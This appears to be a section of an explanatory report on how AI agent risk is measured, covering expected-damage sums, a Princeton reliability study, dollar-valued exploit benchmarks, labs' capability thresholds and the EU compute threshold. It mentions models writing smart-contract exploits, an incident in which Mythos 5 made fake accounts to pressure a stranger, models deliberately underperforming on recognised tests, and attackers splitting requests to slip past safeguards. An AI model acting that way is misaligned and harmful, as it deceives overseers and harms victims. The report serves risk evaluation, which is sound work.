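An opportunity is an occasion on which a harmful outcome could happen, such as a payment that could go wrong or a criminal who decides to attack someone. For each outcome, let n be the number of opportunities in a year, P the chance that an opportunity ends in harm, and L the average damage when it does. The expected damage from that outcome is n × P × L, and the agent's total risk is the sum over all the outcomes:

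risk = n₁P₁L₁ + n₂P₂L₂ + n₃P₃L₃ + …

The number of attempts affects P. If an attacker can try k times without being noticed, P is pass@k multiplied by the chance that the rest of the attack works. If a payment has to be right the first time, P is the agent's failure rate. A more capable agent can therefore reduce the payment's term in the sum, where harm comes from failure, while increasing the attack's term, where harm comes from success.

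Here is an example with invented numbers. Agent C succeeds at 70% of ordinary tasks and Agent D at 30%, so companies give C ten times as much work. Twenty criminals a year use each agent, and each can make 50 attempts at an exploit. C writes a working exploit in 0.1% of attempts and D in 5%, so each criminal has a 4.9% chance of getting one from C and a 92% chance from D. One working exploit in ten leads to a successful attack.

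| Outcome | Agent C (average 70%) | Agent D (average 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment, costing $500 | 100,000 × 0.1% × $500 = $50,000 | 10,000 × 2% × $500 = $100,000 |
| Deleted database, costing $200,000 | 1,000 × 0.1% × $200,000 = $200,000 | 100 × 1% × $200,000 = $200,000 |
| Successful attack, costing $5 million | 20 × 0.49% × $5 million = $490,000 | 20 × 9.2% × $5 million = $9.2 million |
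| **Total** | **$740,000** | **$9.5 million** |

Agent D has less than half of C's average reliability but about thirteen times C's risk, even though D fails at 95% of its attempts to write an exploit. Nearly all of D's risk comes from the attacks, so making it better at payments would barely change the total. Limiting each criminal to one attempt would lower D's total a lot, to $800,000, and C's to $260,000.

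The table assumes that the criminals could do nothing without AI. If they would have succeeded 5% of the time anyway, D is responsible only for the increase from 5% to 9.2%, called its uplift, which accounts for about $4.2 million of the harm. But an agent that makes attacks easier may also attract new criminals, which would raise n.

Tests of an agent mostly help estimate P. Estimates of n and L depend on evidence about attackers and their targets, and they can be badly wrong. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. The total also doesn't show how the damage is distributed. An expected loss of $10 million could mean a thousand losses of $10,000 or a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion, and a government might reasonably care much more about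 the second.

### The Princeton reliability study

The most developed alternative to a single success rate comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use twelve measures of four properties, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
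- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when a tool breaks, the format of the data changes or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether its confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks the rules of its task, and how serious the violations are.

The final version of the study adds newer models, for a total of 15 released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested agents on GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also tried five rewordings of the instructions and introduced faults in the tools.

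In the final version, reliability still lagged behind accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways. The researchers used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold on each, which is a narrow basis for general claims.

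The Princeton study's consistency score shows why reliability is different from danger. For each task, the score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores only 0.36. The first version of the study reported scores of 30% to 75%, which were probably too low because a faulty formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. The corrected scores range from 55% to 87%.

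An agent that fails all five runs scores 100% on consistency, just like one that succeeds in all five, because it always gets the same result. The least accurate model in the table succeeded at only 16.7% of tasks but scored 80% on consistency, while a model that succeeded at 71.1% of tasks scored 71%. A criminal would much prefer an agent that writes a working exploit half the time, and so scores zero, to one that never writes one and scores 100%.

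### Why safety has its own score

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score that excludes safety. To score safety, they multiply the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An AI judge rates each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1).

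Suppose an agent behaves well in 99% of tasks and does something catastrophic in the other 1%, giving it a safety score of 0.99. If it scores 0.80 on each of the other three properties, its overall reliability is 0.80. Including safety in the average would raise that to 0.85, despite the catastrophes. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a separate, hard constraint, so improvements elsewhere cannot offset any decline in it.

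Even a separate score can hide a catastrophe, because it is still an average. An agent that commits the most serious violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks, because the most serious violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. The number of high-severity violations is more informative. High-severity violations were rare in the airline tasks, and recent models broke far fewer rules overall. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

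The study covers only ordinary variation and accidental faults. Nobody tried to trick the agents or use them in an attack, so the safety scores apply to accidents, not misuse, and a model could score close to 1 and still write exploits on request.

### Counting severity in dollars

Severity is easiest to measure in cryptocurrency thefts, because every stolen coin has a market price. The benchmark SCONE-bench scores models by the value of what they could have stolen, and the 12 smart contracts that Mythos Preview exploited are from its updated version. Cheng and colleagues took the contracts from real attacks reported after 1 January 2026, by which time the models' training data had ended, and ran the tests on simulated blockchains. With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

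That averages $2.9 million per contract, but the $35 million was probably spread very unevenly, and a few contracts may account for much of it. Cheng and colleagues publish only the total, but they attribute most of the $15 million gap to Mythos Preview being the only model to exploit every contract. No other model could exploit one called Makina, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only other model that could exploit one called Truebit.

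In the original benchmark, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested models on 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after most of the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of the contracts, worth up to $4.6 million, and two contracts made up 92% of that sum. An agent that could exploit only those two would take about $4.2 million with a success rate of 6%, while one that could exploit only the other 17 would take about $370,000 with a success rate of 50%.

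Two successful attacks on the same contract can also differ in severity. In attacks on a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also attacked other places with the same weakness. A benchmark that recorded only success or failure would have scored the two models equally.

The difficulty of an exploit did not predict the damage. Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the complexity of a contract's code and the size of the theft. One fairly simple contract lost $104 million. The damage depended on how much money the contract held at the time, which has nothing to do with the agent's skill.

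Low severity can also make an alarming skill nearly harmless. In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. It found two flaws worth a total of $3,694, and the search cost $3,476, so a thief would have made a profit of about $218. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500 at the time of the test but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was at stake.

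Adding up dollars can overstate a model's progress. According to Cheng and colleagues, the amount Anthropic's best models can take has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. If a few contracts hold most of the money, learning to exploit one more of them can look like a large gain in skill, so the number of contracts exploited is a useful check on the total. Most harms also have no market price, so an evaluator comparing a stolen medical record with a blackout would have to judge their value.

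### Thresholds for dangerous skills

The big AI companies set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one. Morris and colleagues write that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use their frameworks to look for spikes in critical abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make weapons of mass destruction. An agent's success rate on freelance work would not trigger any of these thresholds.

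OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject them.

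GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, its highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, explains that the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra reached this level even though it had failed most of the challenges (140 of 226) in Irregular's hardest test suite.

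The thresholds and safeguards keep changing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra neared the Critical level, and that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the risks before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's aspiration is for this document to be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

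Anthropic has two quite different kinds of threshold. One, which it revised in May, covers the production of new chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). Another covers AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate would take one year. This threshold is defined by an outcome that would require many abilities, rather than by a single skill. When Anthropic decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its earlier threshold for AI research, it admitted that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

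Anthropic's policy has also moved towards estimating overall risk. Since February it has required Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all the models Anthropic has released. They can cover safeguards, attackers and severity, which a threshold for one skill leaves out. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports.

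### Europe's threshold for computing power

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a broad measure to decide which models need the closest attention. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding this threshold, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

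A common estimate of the number of training operations is 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The estimate is the same whether the training text is poetry or computer code, so it is no more specific to hacking than an average score is.

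The presumption based on computing power only decides which developers have to look for danger, though. Those above the line have to assess systemic risks, in practice with specific tests, and reduce them. The EU's code of practice names four risks they should examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its safety work fits the code and a Californian law. The framework applies the legal term "systemic risk" to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might get around human oversight.

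A filter of this kind can miss a small model trained specifically to hack. It can also miss models that do well because their users spend a lot on running them, which can partly make up for less training.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted analysis by ai-today.org, reports that OpenAI wants developers to use another broad measure, perplexity, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a safety threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold.

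### Two releases shaped by one skill

According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Yet the model failed to exploit most of the flaws in ExploitGym. If Anthropic had restricted only models that could exploit most flaws, it could have released Mythos Preview to the public in April.

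No published threshold for hacking automatically triggered the decision. The revision history of Anthropic's policy mentions thresholds for weapons and AI research, but none for cyberattacks. Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to take precautions beyond those the policy requires.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. This limits the uses that worry the company without withholding the model, so someone who wants a floor plan can still use Fable 5's full capabilities. The safeguards depend on recognising dangerous requests, which is difficult when an attacker divides the work into harmless-looking pieces, as the spies who used Claude Code did.

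Restrictions like these delay wide access to dangerous skills. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. The case for restrictions also depends on the quality of the tests behind them. If GPT-5.5 had been equally good at hacking, as some sceptics believed, restricting only one of the two models would have been hard to justify.

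### Charting peaks and floors

Morris and colleagues propose that developers publish a chart of each model's strengths and weaknesses compared with people. They want evaluators to track both the model's strongest abilities, or peaks, and the general level of ability beneath them, which they call the floor. A rising floor may make new peaks more likely, and it may give a model the other skills that a complicated attack requires. Morris and colleagues wrote as individuals, and their proposal is not Google DeepMind's official policy.

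The chart's categories would matter a great deal. Morris and colleagues consider three kinds: mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, and the work people actually use AI for. Ten or twenty mental abilities make a readable chart, but exploit writing would be hidden within one or more of them. One European list of job skills has about 14,000 entries, too many for anyone to take in. To judge risk, it would make sense to keep the broad categories and add a separate line for each skill that a serious attack needs.

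The chart is more useful for this purpose than the jaggedness index that summarises it. The index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model counts as smoother. But the mathematics score rose from 1.99 to 2.29 standard deviations above the human experts. The index fell because visual reasoning, the weaker skill, improved even more. If the stronger skill had been hacking, the model would have become more dangerous even as its index fell.

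Capping extreme values causes a similar problem. In an example from Morris and colleagues, any result more than three standard deviations above the human average counts as three. A model could go from three standard deviations to ten in exploit writing without changing its chart or its index, so someone using either to look for a dangerous peak would miss the increase.

### Objections to testing single skills

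Evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of. The sum at the beginning of this section has the same gap, because it omits any outcome that nobody lists. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a stranger, which a test of exploit writing would not have measured. Broad measures can prompt evaluators to look again even when nobody knows what to look for, but they don't identify the danger, so someone still has to investigate.

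Badly run tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its safety evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. But an attacker would use the best of several attempts, so a test that doesn't allow this fails to measure what an attacker could achieve. A model that recognises a test might also deliberately underperform.

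Scoring rules can also understate risk. When Cheng and colleagues also counted the ExploitGym tasks in which Mythos Preview broke in through an unintended flaw, its total rose from 157 to 226, or 25% of the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the total rose from 15 to 36. Excluding these cases makes sense when measuring a particular skill, but not when measuring risk, because an attacker can use either kind of flaw.

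Broad measures, such as training compute or average score, cost less than tests of specific skills and are harder to evade. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will take, and regulators can check that figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. A developer could train a model to fail one hacking test while keeping most of its other abilities, but reducing its training or average score enough to escape notice would usually make it worse at work that customers pay for.

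How much a cheap measure saves over a full test depends on the danger. Running GPT-5.5 on all of ExploitGym cost about $31,000, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. The biology trial with novices took eight weeks and 153 participants but did not settle whether AI helped. Testing every skill in every new model that way would be impractical, so a cheap measure that shows which models warrant a full trial would be valuable. False alarms from a broad filter also do little harm, provided that detailed tests come before any decision to restrict the model.

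### Where an average is the right tool

Average reliability is enough to calculate expected damage when each task allows one attempt, every failure causes about the same loss, and the test resembles the real work. The expected damage is n × (1 − m) × L, where n is the number of tasks, m is the success rate, and L is the loss per failure. If a shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds a year with 95% accuracy and each mistake loses the shop $20, the shop should expect to lose about $10,000 a year. An agent with 97% accuracy would save it $4,000.

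Average reliability is also a reasonable basis for many business decisions, such as how many staff a company needs to correct an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues add that how reliable an agent must be depends on how much people supervise it. An agent that gets 90% of its tasks right and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks everything, but unacceptable if no one checks its work.

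The simple calculation fails when one mistake can cost far more than the others. The shop's agent with 95% accuracy would make 500 mistakes a year. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing customer records, at a cost of $1 million, the expected annual loss would rise from $10,000 to about $510,000, even though the agent's accuracy would still be 95%.
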